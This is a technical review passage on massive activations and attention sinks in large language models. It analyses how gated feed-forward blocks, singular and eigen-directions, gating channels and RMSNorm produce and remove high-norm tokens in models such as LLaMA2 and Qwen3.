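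The published figures for LLaMA2-7B allow a rough calculation. Wang and colleagues found that initial tokens have a projection of around 1.5 just before the feed-forward block of layer 2, and their average norm after it is 932.25. If the response is linear, the gain is about 620. Suppose also that $e(x)$ is perpendicular to $u_1$ and has a length of 47, like an ordinary token at that layer:

| Projection onto the trigger direction | Length along $u_1$ | Total length | Angle from $u_1$ |
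|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 930 | 931 | 2.9° |
| 0.5 | 310 | 314 | 8.6° |
| 0.05 | 31 | 56 | 57° |
| 0 | 0 | 47 | 90° |

Two tokens with projections of 1.2 and 1.8 would have different lengths but nearly the same direction. The norm threshold of 500 used for the angle measurements corresponds to a projection of about 0.8, and every token above it lies within 5.4 degrees of $u_1$ in this illustration. The calculation also explains the alignment that Sun and colleagues measured across the step-up block, because the inputs can differ as long as each has a large enough component along the trigger direction.

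The gain of 620 compares hidden states before and after the whole block, so it includes the effect of RMSNorm and is not the leading singular value of $F$. RMSNorm stretches a vector of length 3.49 to length 64, which multiplies the projection by 18, from 1.5 to about 27.5. $F$ leaves out the division by length, so it would need a singular value equal to the remaining factor, 34, to reproduce the measured norm.

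### The input direction that causes the jump

To find the trigger direction, Wang and colleagues decomposed $F$, the matrix for the feed-forward block of layer 2, and fed its right singular vectors one at a time into the actual block. These are mutually perpendicular unit vectors, and there are as many of them as channels. Only the leading one produced an output with a very large norm. In plots for the same twelve additional models, the leading vector set off the jump in each model's step-up layer.

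This is stronger evidence than the small angles in one respect, because the researchers used the matrix only to choose the inputs and measured the response of the real, nonlinear block. It was not obvious that a linear fit would find the right input. If the random inputs for the fit have length 64, like normalized hidden states, their projection onto any given direction is typically about 1, whereas an initial token's is about 27.5 after normalization. The fit therefore relies almost entirely on weak responses. It still finds the direction that causes the strong response, but there is little reason to trust its estimate of that response's strength, particularly as later analyses found roughly quadratic growth.

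Testing a full set of perpendicular inputs one at a time doesn't determine how a gated block responds to mixtures of them. It would for a linear block, whose response to a mixture is the sum of its responses to the parts. Suppose one direction affects only the output of $W_{\text{gate}}$ and another only the output of $W_{\text{up}}$. Each alone gives a product of zero, but a mixture of the two could give a large output, which the test would miss. The test also tries each vector with only one sign, although the gate treats positive and negative inputs differently. It therefore shows that the leading vector is sufficient for a jump, but not whether other inputs could cause one.

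Initial tokens are only partly aligned with the trigger direction. A projection of 1.5 in a vector of length 3.49 corresponds to an angle of about 65 degrees and accounts for less than a fifth of the squared length. When Wang and colleagues moved the same tokens to the second position, the projection became much smaller; 최 describes it as mostly zero or negative. If the gain were linear, with a constant value of 620, a token with the average norm for ordinary tokens after the block, 46.88, could have a projection of no more than about 0.08 in either direction. Any ordinary token with a projection well outside that range would contradict a constant gain.

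The attention block of layer 2 can help to supply the projection. The factorization

$$L = (I+F)(I+A)$$

makes this visible, since $F$ receives $x + Ax$ and not $x$. For the initial token, $A$ acts in the same way in every text, apart from RMSNorm's rescaling. The input direction to which the whole layer responds most strongly can therefore differ from the trigger direction of its feed-forward block, while the output direction stays nearly the same.

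### Persistence through the middle layers

Small updates barely turn a long vector, as estimated earlier, but they can turn an ordinary token's vector much further. Suppose each of the 28 layers from 3 to 30 adds an update of length 10, perpendicular to the vector. If the updates are also perpendicular to one another, they add up to a length of $10\sqrt{28}\approx 53$, which turns a vector of length 932 by about 3 degrees and an ordinary token's vector of length 47 by about 48 degrees. If they all point the same way, they add up to 280, which turns the long vector by about 17 degrees and the ordinary one by about 80 degrees.

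The linear approximation cannot reproduce this protection because it omits RMSNorm's division by length. Multiplying a vector $x$ by a thousand also multiplies $Rx$ by a thousand, so $I+R$ turns a vector by the same angle whatever its length. In the real model, RMSNorm removes the length before each block computes its update, so the update does not grow with the vector and turns a longer vector less.

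The large angles at layers 3 to 30 show that the strongest output of each layer's matrix is roughly perpendicular to the high-norm direction. This doesn't prove that the direction survives, because a perpendicular update can also turn a vector. For example, an update of length 300 would turn a vector of length 932 by 18 degrees. Wang and colleagues start from the observation that these layers hardly modify the high-norm tokens, and therefore find the large angles unsurprising. The evidence that the direction persists comes from the tokens' measured norms and angles. Both Wang and colleagues and Shi and colleagues explain this persistence by the residual stream.

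### The step-down layer and its eigenvalue

A leading singular vector identifies the direction in which a layer can write its largest output. At layer 31 this seems the wrong tool, because the layer makes long vectors short. Wang and colleagues therefore turned to eigenvectors. If $x$ is a high-norm token and the layer reduces it to almost nothing, then

$$(I+R)x\approx 0,\qquad\text{so}\qquad Rx\approx -x.$$

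The token should then be close to an eigenvector of $R$ with a negative eigenvalue. At layer 31, the nearest eigenvector is only 2.86 degrees away, and the paper describes its eigenvalue as "relatively large" and negative. Eigenvalues of such matrices can be complex, but the relevant ones had imaginary parts close to zero, so the researchers used only the real parts.

The small angle adds less to the singular-vector result than it may seem to. If one response dominates $R$, so that $R\approx\sigma uv^{\mathsf T}$, then

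$$Ru\approx\sigma(v\cdot u)\,u.$$

The output direction $u$ is then automatically an eigenvector, unless it is perpendicular to the input direction $v$. This also explains why layer 2 has an eigenvector near the high-norm direction, even though nothing needs cancelling there. The sign of the eigenvalue is the new information. It is positive at layer 2, so the matrix would amplify a vector already pointing in the high-norm direction, and negative at layer 31, so the matrix opposes such a vector.

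The size of the eigenvalue is harder to reconcile with the argument. Exact cancellation requires an eigenvalue of −1. But if $Ru=-u$, then $(I+R)u=0$, so $L$ maps input along $u$ to zero, while the argument also requires $u$ to be nearly the output direction of $L$'s strongest response. The matrix $D$ in the introductory example has this problem. It cancels $(0,1)$ exactly, so the leading left singular vector of $I+D$ is $(1,0)$, at right angles to the direction $D$ cancels.

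Both results can hold if the layer reads from one direction and writes to another. Take $R=10\,uw^{\mathsf T}$, where $u$ and $w$ have length 1 and $w\cdot u=-0.1$. The eigenvalue for $u$ is −1, so cancellation is exact, and $u$ is still the leading output direction of $I+R$, with a gain of about 10. But this layer would add 200 along the high-norm direction $u$ to an ordinary token with a component of 20 along $w$. Wang and colleagues conclude from their eigenvalue analysis that the step-down layer does not create new high-norm tokens. That conclusion also requires ordinary tokens to have only a small component along the input direction $w$ when they reach the layer.

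RMSNorm offers a simpler way out. A high-norm token of length 932 enters layer 31, but the feed-forward block receives a version scaled down to length 64. To cancel the original, the block has to write a vector 14.6 times as long as its input. The matrix $F$ leaves out the scaling, so if the feed-forward block does most of the cancelling, the eigenvalue of $R$ must be about

$$-\frac{932}{64}\approx -14.6.$$

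With this value, $I+R$ multiplies a vector along $u$ by −13.6, which is large enough to make $u$ the leading singular vector if the matrix stretches other directions only modestly. An eigenvalue well below −1 also fits the description "relatively large" better than one near −1. But taken literally, the same matrix would turn a vector of length 932 into one of length about 12,700 pointing the opposite way. The linear approximation therefore gives the correct axis and the correct sign of the change, but it gives a decrease in norm only when the omitted division by length is restored.

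Restoring the normalization also changes the prediction for high-norm tokens whose vectors differ in length. An eigenvalue of −1 would cancel a high-norm vector of any length, because the subtraction grows in proportion to the vector. A real layer receives almost the same normalized input from every high-norm token, so it should subtract almost the same vector from each. In the LLaMA2-7B example that Sun and colleagues published in 2024, the massive activations imply vector lengths of about 3,040 and 930, if they belong to two tokens as their ratios suggest. Subtracting a vector of length 930 from both would leave about 2,100 in the longer one. Both vectors could be cancelled only if layer 31 responded to the small differences in direction between them, or if layer 32 did part of the subtraction. Measuring both tokens just before and after layer 31 would show whether the subtraction is proportional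 or constant.

The direction must also be accurate. If a layer subtracts a vector of exactly the right length but 2.93 degrees off, it leaves a remainder with a norm of about 48, similar to that of an ordinary token's vector at layer 2. The layer's actual error may be smaller, because 2.93 degrees is the error of the matrix approximation.

### An axis without a sign

The sign of a singular vector pair is arbitrary. If $u_1$ and $v_1$ are a leading pair, so are $-u_1$ and $-v_1$. The 2024 work on DINOv2 explicitly treats a singular defect direction and its negative as the same, and the later study reports acute angles between predicted and measured directions. An angle reported as 6.05 degrees could have been 173.95 degrees if the software had returned the opposite sign.

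A linear layer would also produce high-norm tokens in both directions along $u_1$. A projection of 1.5 gives a vector of length 930, and a projection of −1.5 gives an equally long vector in the opposite direction. Real high-norm tokens do not split this way. If 1 percent of those in LLaMA2-7B pointed opposite to the rest, about 2 percent of all pairs would be nearly 180 degrees apart. These pairs alone would add 3.5 degrees to the average angle, which is more than the measured average of 3.12 degrees.

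The linear account does not by itself explain why the outputs all have the same sign. One possibility is that no token reaches the step-up block with a large negative projection. Another is that the gate causes it, since SiLU maps large negative values to nearly zero, so reversing the input may not reverse the output. The published projections fit the first explanation for tokens in the first two positions. To test the second, one could feed the leading right singular vector into the block with both signs and compare the two outputs.

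## Nonlinear analysis of the weights: quadratic growth and a gating channel

A gated feed-forward block multiplies two functions of the same input, so doubling a strong input can quadruple the output, whereas a matrix would only double it. Sun and colleagues (2026) therefore approximated the block with a quadratic function, which explains why the massive channels rise together in fixed ratios. In *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models*, Mao, Chen and colleagues (2026) reject one of the approximation's assumptions for most models and trace the jump in these channels to a single coordinate of the block's input.

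### The block as a sum of columns

Let $x$ be the normalized input to the step-up block, $g_j$ and $u_j$ the $j$-th rows of $W_{\text{gate}}$ and $W_{\text{up}}$, and $p_j$ the $j$-th column of $W_{\text{down}}$. The block's output is then

$$F(x)=\sum_j \mathrm{SiLU}(g_j\cdot x)\,(u_j\cdot x)\,p_j .$$

Each term corresponds to one entry, or unit, of the intermediate vector, and the unit's value scales its column in the output. If a single unit outweighs all others, the output lies along that unit's column for every input, and the input affects only the output's length and sign.

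SiLU leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged, so a strongly active unit contributes roughly $(g_j\cdot x)(u_j\cdot x)$, which grows quadratically with the input. *PowLU* (2026) identifies this growth as a source of outliers in training and proposes a different activation function to limit it.

Sun and colleagues tested how far SiLU can be ignored in LLaMA2-7B, using 1,024 sentences from C4, a collection of web text. They compared the vector $W_{\text{gate}}x$ before and after SiLU in the step-up and step-down blocks. For high-norm tokens, its direction and length stayed largely the same. If SiLU is replaced by the identity function, output channel $k$ becomes

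$$F(x)_k\approx\sum_j p_{kj}\,(g_j\cdot x)(u_j\cdot x)=x^{\mathsf T}S_kx,\qquad S_k=\tfrac12\sum_j p_{kj}\,(g_ju_j^{\mathsf T}+u_jg_j^{\mathsf T}).$$

Every output channel has its own symmetric matrix $S_k$. In LLaMA2-7B, the matrices of the massive channels are far larger than the rest, and a single eigenvalue $\lambda_k$ exceeds the others by orders of magnitude. The eigenvectors that belong to these eigenvalues are also nearly the same for all massive channels. With $s$ as this common unit vector,

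$$F(x)_k\approx\lambda_k\,(s\cdot x)^2 .$$

The vector $s$ is the trigger direction of the quadratic account.

### Why the massive channels keep fixed ratios

RMSNorm gives $x$ a length of exactly $\sqrt d$ if its learned scale factors are absorbed into $W_{\text{gate}}$ and $W_{\text{up}}$. If $\theta$ is the angle between $x$ and $s$, then $s\cdot x=\sqrt d\cos\theta$, and

$$F(x)_k\approx\lambda_k\,d\cos^2\theta .$$

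Sun and colleagues print the last step as $\lambda_k\sqrt d\cos\theta$, apparently forgetting to square the projection. The correct form gives the massive channels $1,\dots,m$ the values

$$d\cos^2\theta\;(\lambda_1,\lambda_2,\dots,\lambda_m).$$

Only the factor in front depends on the token, so a token with $\cos\theta=0.6$ receives a vector four times as long as one with $\cos\theta=0.3$, but in the same direction. This direction is the same for every text because the eigenvalues depend only on the weights.

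The weights also explain why the channels share an eigenvector. Sun and colleagues found that the massive channels have unusually large entries in $W_{\text{down}}$ for certain units, and that the gate and up rows of those units are nearly parallel. Suppose one such unit $j$ dominates and $u_j$ is a multiple of $g_j$. Then $S_k$ is $p_{kj}$ times the same matrix for every $k$, so all massive channels have $g_j$ as their leading eigenvector, and their eigenvalues are in the same ratios as the entries of column $p_j$.

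One eigenvalue dominates only if the gate and up rows are nearly parallel. For a unit whose rows form an angle $\varphi$, the two nonzero eigenvalues of $S_k$ are proportional to $\cos\varphi+1$ and $\cos\varphi-1$. They have equal magnitude when the rows are perpendicular, and one falls to zero as the rows become parallel. *Dissecting Outlier Dynamics in LLM NVFP4 Pretraining* (2026) reports that gate and up rows become steadily more aligned during training, and attributes this to weight decay, a penalty on large weights.

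### A check with the full gate

Ngnawé, Pequignot and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Spike*, tested the quadratic formula on other models. They studied vision-language models, which pass image patches to a language model as additional tokens, and also analysed the underlying text models. With SiLU left in place, they used only the weights to search for the input direction that makes a block write the largest value to a massive channel. In every model, the direction they found had a cosine of 0.999 to 1.000 with the eigenvector from the quadratic approximation.

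They also fed this eigenvector into the real block. Since $\cos\theta=1$ in that case, the output should be $\lambda d$:

| Model | Layer | Eigenvalue (magnitude) | $\lambda d$ | Actual output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 7 | 17.6 | 72,090 | 70,707 |
| Mistral-NeMo-12B | 3 | 1.2 | 6,144 | 6,662 |
| Qwen3-4B | 17 | 14.8 | 37,888 | 37,893 |
| Qwen3-8B | 17 | 19.5 | 79,872 | 79,630 |
| Qwen3-14B | 20 | 36.7 | 187,904 | 186,333 |
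| Qwen3-32B | 44 | 71.7 | 367,104 | 365,735 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 39 | 16.7 | 85,504 | 85,273 |

The formula is within 2 percent of the actual output in every row except Mistral-NeMo-12B, where rounding the eigenvalue causes some of the error. Without the squares, it would give only 1,126 for the first row. Layer 7 of Qwen3-8B and layer 3 of Mistral-NeMo-12B are step-up layers for ordinary text. The other five rows show later layers that enlarge certain image tokens.

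Real tokens are much less closely aligned with the trigger direction. In Qwen3-8B, the first token enters layer 7 with a cosine of 0.46 to this direction, and the formula predicts a value of about 15,300 for that cosine. Three vision-language models built on Qwen3-8B have values of 13,440, 19,328 and 24,448 at the corresponding token after the same layer. The prediction has the right order of magnitude, but the comparison is rough because further training changed these models.

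Squaring the projection also separates high-norm tokens from ordinary ones more sharply. A token with a cosine of 0.46 has 23 times the projection of one with a cosine of 0.02, but about 530 times the output. Ordinary tokens can therefore have larger projections than the linear account of LLaMA2-7B allowed, in which a projection above about 0.08 would have made them too long. If growth is quadratic and a projection of 1.5 gives a norm of 932, a norm of 47 corresponds to a projection of 0.34, assuming both tokens enter the block with the same length.

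### Blocks that could produce a jump but don't

Sun and colleagues found exceptionally large matrices $S_k$ in LLaMA2-7B only in the step-up and step-down blocks, so in that model the weights alone indicate where the norm will rise. This isn't true of every model. Ngnawé and colleagues examined 722 feed-forward blocks in 18 text models and found 237 that could add more than 5,000 to a massive channel given the right input.

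Qwen3-4B has ten such blocks among its 36. Layers 2 and 3 could each add more than 7,000 to the massive channel, but they add only 0 and 4 to the high-norm token. Layer 7 adds 11,072. In Qwen3-8B, the largest possible output of layer 3 is 26 times that of layer 7, yet the jump occurs at layer 7. In these models, a block's capacity for extreme output is a poor predictor of whether it will produce any, because the trigger directions differ from block to block and the early layers determine which of these directions the first token approaches.

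### The sign of the output

The linear account did not explain why high-norm tokens never point in opposite directions. Reversing the input to a quadratic form leaves the output unchanged, because $(-s\cdot x)^2=(s\cdot x)^2$, so inputs aligned with the trigger direction and inputs opposed to it would give outputs of the same sign.

In the quadratic approximation, which uses an identity gate, reversing the input makes both factors of a unit negative, so their product is still positive. In the real block, one of the two input directions gives almost no output, because SiLU switches a unit off when its gate input is large and negative. Ngnawé and colleagues observed this in the later layers of the Qwen models, where an input along the eigenvector with the most negative eigenvalue gave outputs between −86,000 and −608,000, while the reversed input gave almost nothing. Reversing the input therefore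 does not reverse the output in either the quadratic approximation or the real block.

A block can still have separate trigger directions for positive and negative output. The later Qwen layers have large eigenvalues of both signs, so their weights would allow high-norm tokens that point in opposite directions. But the massive channel had the same sign in all 765 runs that Ngnawé and colleagues checked across five Qwen models. The constant sign in these later layers must therefore depend on the inputs they receive. Layer 7 of Qwen3-8B is less able to produce the opposite sign, because its leading eigenvalue is 41 times as large as the next.

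### The dispute over the identity assumption

Mao and colleagues repeated the comparison of $W_{\text{gate}}x$ before and after SiLU in six models. They used the first tokens of short random sequences, and both numbers should be close to 1 if SiLU acts as the identity:

| Model | Cosine similarity | Ratio of lengths |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2-7B | 0.9719 | 0.8103 |
| DeepSeek-R1-8B | 0.9215 | 0.7720 |
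| LLaMA-3.2-1B | 0.8623 | 0.6232 |
| Ministral-3-3B | 0.7895 | 0.7897 |
| QwQ-32B | 0.2990 | 0.1186 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.2276 | 0.1564 |

They conclude that the assumption holds approximately only in LLaMA-2-7B, the model for which Sun and colleagues had demonstrated it, though DeepSeek-R1-8B comes close to the same values. The assumption clearly fails for the vector as a whole in QwQ-32B and Qwen2.5-1.5B.

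But the quadratic account only requires SiLU to leave unchanged the few units that produce the massive activations, not the whole vector. Suppose one unit has a gate input of 20 and a hundred others have −10. SiLU keeps the 20 and reduces the others to almost zero, so the cosine and the ratio of lengths between the vectors before and after SiLU are both about 0.2. The test fails badly even though the unit with the large output passed through unchanged. The quadratic approximation is still good if the other hundred units would have contributed little to the output.

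If SiLU leaves some entries unchanged and sets the rest to zero, the cosine equals the ratio of lengths. In Ministral-3-3B the two values are almost identical, 0.7895 and 0.7897, which suggests that SiLU mostly switches units off in that model. Applying the test only to the units that contribute most to the output could settle the question for all six models.

The results of Ngnawé and colleagues also favour the narrower reading, since their search kept SiLU and still found the quadratic eigenvector. These results show that the approximation can identify the right trigger direction, but they come from different models and mostly from later layers, so they do not establish that it works in the step-up blocks of QwQ-32B or Qwen2.5-1.5B.

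SiLU can't be an exact identity for the linear account to work either. It can be written as

$$\mathrm{SiLU}(z)=\frac z2+\frac z2\tanh\frac z2 .$$

The product of the first term and $u_j\cdot x$ does not change when $x$ changes sign. The best linear fit to such a function is zero if the random inputs are symmetric around zero. The fit that Wang and colleagues used to find the trigger direction therefore depends entirely on the second term, which an identity gate would not have.

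### A single input channel

Mao and colleagues searched the input of the step-up block for the cause of the jump. They began with LLaMA-3.2-1B, whose hidden states have 2,048 channels, and gave it five sequences of five random tokens without a start symbol. One sequence began with the Czech word "stejně". When this token entered the feed-forward block of layer 2, its value in channel 894 was 8.807, and its values in all other channels were below 2 in magnitude. The four later tokens had values of 0.814, −0.763, 0.335 and 1.029 in channel 894. Only the first token left the block with massive activations, which reach about 400 in this model. The researchers call channel 894 the massive activation gating channel.

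They then fed the block random vectors that represented no token. They drew each coordinate from a Pareto distribution, which occasionally produces very large values, and gave it a random sign. The output had massive activations when they moved the largest value into channel 894, but not when they moved it into channel 0 or channel 1742. A large value in channel 894 is therefore enough to cause the jump even when the other coordinates are random. They tested only two other channels, so one of the remaining 2,045, or a combination of several, might have a similar effect.

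A more extreme distribution also produced larger massive activations, about 400 instead of 40. This does not confirm quadratic growth, because the largest of 2,048 raw draws is typically about 5 in the milder distribution and about 3,000 in the more extreme one. Quadratic growth would have produced a far greater increase unless the researchers rescaled the inputs.

### The theorem and the dominant column

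Mao and colleagues support the experiment with a theorem about what happens when one input channel becomes very large. Write the input as $x=c\,e_i+r$, where $c$ is the value in channel $i$, $e_i$ is the unit vector along that channel, and $r$ contains all other channels. The gate input of unit $j$ is then

$$g_j\cdot x=c\,g_{ji}+g_j\cdot r .$$

As $c$ grows, the second term becomes negligible. If $g_{ji}$ is positive, SiLU passes on roughly $c\,g_{ji}$, and if it is negative, the unit switches off. The other factor approaches $c\,u_{ji}$. Adding up the remaining units gives

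$$F(x)=c^2\sum_{j:\,g_{ji}>0}g_{ji}\,u_{ji}\,p_j+\text{terms that grow more slowly than }c^2 .$$

The sum does not depend on $r$. When $c$ is large enough, the output therefore points in a fixed direction that the weights determine, and its length grows with the square of $c$. When $c$ is large and negative, the units with negative $g_{ji}$ remain active instead, so the fixed direction can differ, which is why a gating channel has a preferred sign.

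The theorem applies to every input channel of every gated block, so channel 894 must be special because of its coefficients. Mao and colleagues measured each column's contribution by the coefficient $\alpha_j=g_{ji}u_{ji}\lVert p_j\rVert$. For channel 894, column 1417 accounts for 0.9998 of the sum of squared coefficients. The full mixture points only about 0.3 degrees away from that column, which has the same few extreme entries as the massive activations.

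They also scanned all 2,048 input channels and found that channel 894 has the most concentrated coefficients. Measured by entropy, the average concentration across channels is equivalent to an even spread over about 450 columns. Concentration does not measure size, so a channel with a single tiny coefficient would be perfectly concentrated but would never cause a jump. The scan shows that channel 894 produces one output direction, and the experiments with random vectors show that this output can be very large.

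The same analysis of five further models gave these results, with layers counted from one:

| Model | Step-up layer | Gating channel | Sign needed | Main columns of $W_{\text{down}}$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3.2-1B | 2 | 894 | positive | 1417 |
| LLaMA-2-7B | 2 | 310 | positive | 10411, 7890 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 2 | 1395 | negative | 5601, 3295, 3750 |
| QwQ-32B | 5 | 4626 | negative | 11696, 1368 |
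| Ministral-3-3B | 3 | 2 | negative | 0, 2 |
| DeepSeek-R1-8B | 2 | 717 | positive | 2427, 198 |

The procedure limits what the table can show. Mao and colleagues chose the channel in which the average inputs of the first and second tokens differ most, a rule that returns exactly one channel even in a model where several matter. They acknowledge that some models may need an explanation with several gating channels. In QwQ-32B, some of the largest differences were in channels that already carried massive activations, so they went down the ten largest and took the first that did not. They also considered only the three columns with the largest coefficients and discarded those that did not closely resemble the measured output, so the list could contain at most three columns.

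Independent evidence supports one of the two columns that Mao and colleagues found, column 7890. *Rethinking the Role of Tensor Decompositions in Post-Training LLM Compression* (2026) locates LLaMA2-7B's "super weight", the single entry mentioned earlier that writes to massive channel 2533, in that column of an early $W_{\text{down}}$.

### What happens when the channel changes

Mao and colleagues tested whether a single channel controls the jump by changing only that channel. They ran LLaMA-3.2-1B on ten ordinary sentences and replaced the first token's value in channel 894 just before the step-up feed-forward block. They then measured the next layer's sink score, which is the average share of attention the first token receives.

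| Value in channel 894 | Sink score |
|---|---|
| 8.81 (unmodified average) | 0.89 |
| −2.5 and above | about 0.89 |
| −7.5 and below | about 0.46 |

The massive activations were present at a value of 25 and absent at −25. An identity gate cannot explain their absence, because −25 and 25 have the same square. SiLU must be switching off the unit responsible in this step-up block.

The result for moderate values is harder to explain with a single channel. Ordinary tokens have values near 1 or −1 in channel 894, but giving the first token such a value leaves its sink score at about 0.89. An ordinary value in this channel therefore does not make the first token behave like an ordinary token, so the difference must lie at least partly in the other 2,047 channels. A large value in channel 894 is sufficient for massive activations, and a strongly negative value prevents them, but the sink does not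 require a large value.

The other channels supply roughly 22 to 46 percent of the gate input, assuming that a single unit produces the massive activations and that the sink disappears when that unit's gate input, $c\,g_{ji}+g_j\cdot r$, reaches zero. The sink disappears somewhere between $c=-2.5$ and $c=-7.5$, so the other channels have the same effect as an additional 2.5 to 7.5 in channel 894, compared with its normal value of 8.81. If the sink disappears before the gate input reaches zero, the other channels' share is larger.

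With a value of 1 in channel 894, the gate input would then fall to between 31 and 52 percent of its normal size. If the unit's gate and up rows are parallel, the output would fall to between 10 and 27 percent, and a massive activation of 400 would shrink to roughly 40 to 110. This could still be enough for a strong sink, because RMSNorm removes differences in length before the next attention block. The channel may therefore affect the size of the massive activation much more than the attention the token receives. Plotting both the largest activation and the sink score against $c$ would test this.

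The sink score is also an imperfect substitute for that measurement because part of the attention to the first token in this layer does not depend on the jump. The score is still 0.46 after the massive activations disappear, whereas completely even attention would give 0.29 in a ten-token sentence.

### RMSNorm's part in the jump

Both accounts begin with an input that RMSNorm has already rescaled. Shi and colleagues found that in Qwen3-4B, RMSNorm gave the first token and the other tokens outputs of similar length before layer 7. At layer 7, where the jump occurs, the first token's output was much longer than the others.

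Since the division by length gives every vector the same length, the learned scale factors must be responsible for the difference. Shi and colleagues compared how each token's squared length is distributed across channels and confirmed that the first token at layer 7 has more of its length in the channels with large factors. The feed-forward block then magnifies the difference because its output grows roughly with the square of its input, so a scale factor that doubles the component along the trigger direction makes the massive activation about four times as large.

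When Ngnawé and colleagues left the scale factors out of the quadratic form, its eigenvectors were orthogonal to the direction that activates the real block. The factors therefore help determine which hidden states cause a jump, as well as making the jump larger.

When Shi and colleagues also removed the RMSNorm before the feed-forward block, the massive activation remained but was much smaller. When they removed the feed-forward block instead, somewhat elevated values still appeared in the middle layers but faded with depth. They conclude that the feed-forward block creates and sustains the massive activation, while RMSNorm regulates its size.

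Removing RMSNorm removes both the division by length and the scale factors, so the experiment does not isolate the effect of either. Ngnawé and colleagues measured lengths of 20 to 34 for single-token inputs just before the step-up block in a model built on Qwen3-4B. RMSNorm without its scale factors would bring these to 50.6, an increase by a factor of 1.5 to 2.5. If growth is quadratic, losing this rescaling alone would reduce the output by a factor of about 2 to 6, which fits a massive activation that shrinks but does not disappear.

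In the Qwen3 models, the length of the first token's normalized input peaks sharply at the step-up layer, while in Llama 3.1 and Mistral it continues to rise in later layers. Shi and colleagues also place the jump at layer 6 in Llama 3.1 8B and at layer 7 in its instruction-tuned version. But Mao and colleagues place it at layer 2 in DeepSeek-R1-8B, which is built on Llama 3.1 8B, and Ngnawé and colleagues find the largest step at layer 2 in another model with the same base. The evidence for RMSNorm's role is therefore strongest for Qwen3.

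### A trigger direction near a coordinate axis

The two nonlinear accounts explain the output in nearly the same way. A few columns of $W_{\text{down}}$ dominate it, and these columns have the same extreme coordinates, so the weights fix its direction. The accounts differ on the input: Sun and colleagues attribute the jump to alignment with a direction that may involve every channel, while Mao and colleagues attribute it to the value of one channel.

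The formulas are closely related. If the input lies entirely in channel $i$ with value $c$, the quadratic account gives

$$F(x)_k\approx c^2\,(S_k)_{ii},\qquad (S_k)_{ii}=\sum_j p_{kj}\,g_{ji}\,u_{ji}.$$

This is the sum in Mao and colleagues' theorem, except that it also includes the units that SiLU switches off. When one eigenvalue dominates, $(S_k)_{ii}$ is approximately $\lambda_k s_i^2$, where $s_i$ is the component of the trigger direction along channel $i$. So a gating channel could be the largest coordinate of a trigger direction that lies near one axis. If $s_i$ were close to 1, the predictions of the two accounts would be almost the same.

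The experiments on LLaMA-3.2-1B suggest that the trigger direction has a large component in channel 894 but also includes other channels. If the direction were spread evenly over all 2,048 channels, each component would be 0.022, and a large value in channel 894 would have no more effect than one in channel 0. If it were confined to channel 894, giving that channel an ordinary value would make the first token ordinary, but the sink score shows that this does not happen. The value of $s_i^2$ would show how close the direction is to the channel's axis, and it could be calculated for all six models from their weights alone.

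## Tests of which tokens become high-norm

The weights of the step-up block determine the direction of its large output, but they do not explain why tokens as different as a text's first word and its first full stop have a large component along the trigger direction when they reach the block in LLaMA2-7B.

### The first token

The attention block adds to the token at position $i$ the vector

$$y_i=\sum_h\sum_{j\le i}\alpha^{(h)}_{ij}\,M_h\,x_j .$$

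Here $x_j$ is the normalized hidden state of token $j$, $\alpha^{(h)}_{ij}$ is the weight that attention head $h$ gives it, and $M_h$ is the product of that head's value and output matrices. For the first token, which attends only to itself, the sum reduces to multiplication by a fixed matrix $M$:

$$y_1=\Big(\sum_h M_h\Big)x_1=Mx_1 .$$

Sun and colleagues (2026) argue that $M$ steers first tokens towards the trigger direction, whatever word they represent. To test how general the effect is, they put every vocabulary token in first position in seven models and checked for massive activations in the middle layers.

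| Model | Tokens tested | Without massive activations | Share with massive activations |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA2-7B | 32,000 | 113 | 99.65% |
| LLaMA2-13B | 32,000 | 111 | 99.65% |
| Llama 3 8B | 128,256 | 300 | 99.77% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 152,064 | 2,477 | 98.40% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 152,064 | 2,419 | 98.40% |
| Qwen3-8B | 151,936 | 106 | 99.93% |
| Qwen3-14B | 151,936 | 112 | 99.93% |

The percentages are the paper's, although the counts for Qwen2.5-7B give 98.37%. The same tokens rarely had massive activations at later positions. Most of the exceptions are rare characters from scripts with little training text. Their embeddings are still close to their initial values, probably because training seldom updated them.

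Wang and colleagues also replaced the first token's embedding in LLaMA2-7B with random vectors. After layer 2, these vectors were also longer than an ordinary later token, whose average norm there is 46.88, though some were shorter than real first tokens. This result may be consistent with the exceptions in the vocabulary, even though embeddings that training has barely changed are close to random vectors, because the two tests used different criteria. A vector of length 100, for example, is clearly longer than 46.88 but too short to contain a typical massive activation. The untrained tokens may be intermediate cases like this, which the norm threshold of 500 also excluded from the angle measurements.

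The random vectors also indicate that the fixed matrix does not fully explain the result. Reversing the sign of a single token's hidden state reverses the sign of the attention block's output, so with attention alone, a vector and its negative would reach the step-up block with opposite projections onto the trigger direction. SiLU would then switch off the large response for one of them. If the random vectors were spread evenly around zero, about half should have kept a low norm. The feed-forward block of layer 1 probably prevented this, because its output does not simply change sign when its input does.

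### Making a later token attend only to itself

If the first token becomes high-norm because it can attend only to itself, a later token under the same restriction should become high-norm too. In *It's Not RoPE that Creates Sinks*, Kiya, Ohashi and colleagues (2026) tested this on 100 WikiText sequences of 64 tokens without a start symbol. They overrode the attention weights of the token at position 16 so that it attended only to itself. The token's norm rose in all five models, and the token became an attention sink. The table gives the percentage of attention heads in which a position received, on average, more than 0.3 of the attention of the tokens that can attend to it.

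| Model | First position | Position 16, unmodified | Position 16, attending only to itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA2-7B | 93.1 | 0.7 | 84.0 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 92.2 | 0.1 | 74.2 |
| Qwen2-7B | 81.7 | 0.0 | 50.9 |
| Pythia-1B | 73.4 | 0.0 | 47.0 |
| Mistral-7B-v0.3 | 3.4 | 3.7 | 15.1 |

Positions 8 and 32 gave similar results. Changing the first token's positional encoding had little effect. All five models use rotary position embedding (RoPE), which rotates queries and keys by an angle that depends on the token's position. When the researchers gave the first token's key the rotation of a randomly chosen later position, the first position remained a sink in the four models where it had been one. In LLaMA2-7B, the figure fell from 93.1 to 92.7 percent. The researchers did not change the rotation of the queries, so the test doesn't rule out every influence of RoPE.

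The restriction kept 90 to 93 percent of its effect on attention when applied only in layers 1 to 3, but had almost no effect when applied in middle or late layers. This fits the position of the step-up block. For LLaMA2-7B and Qwen2-7B, applying it in layer 1 alone was not enough.

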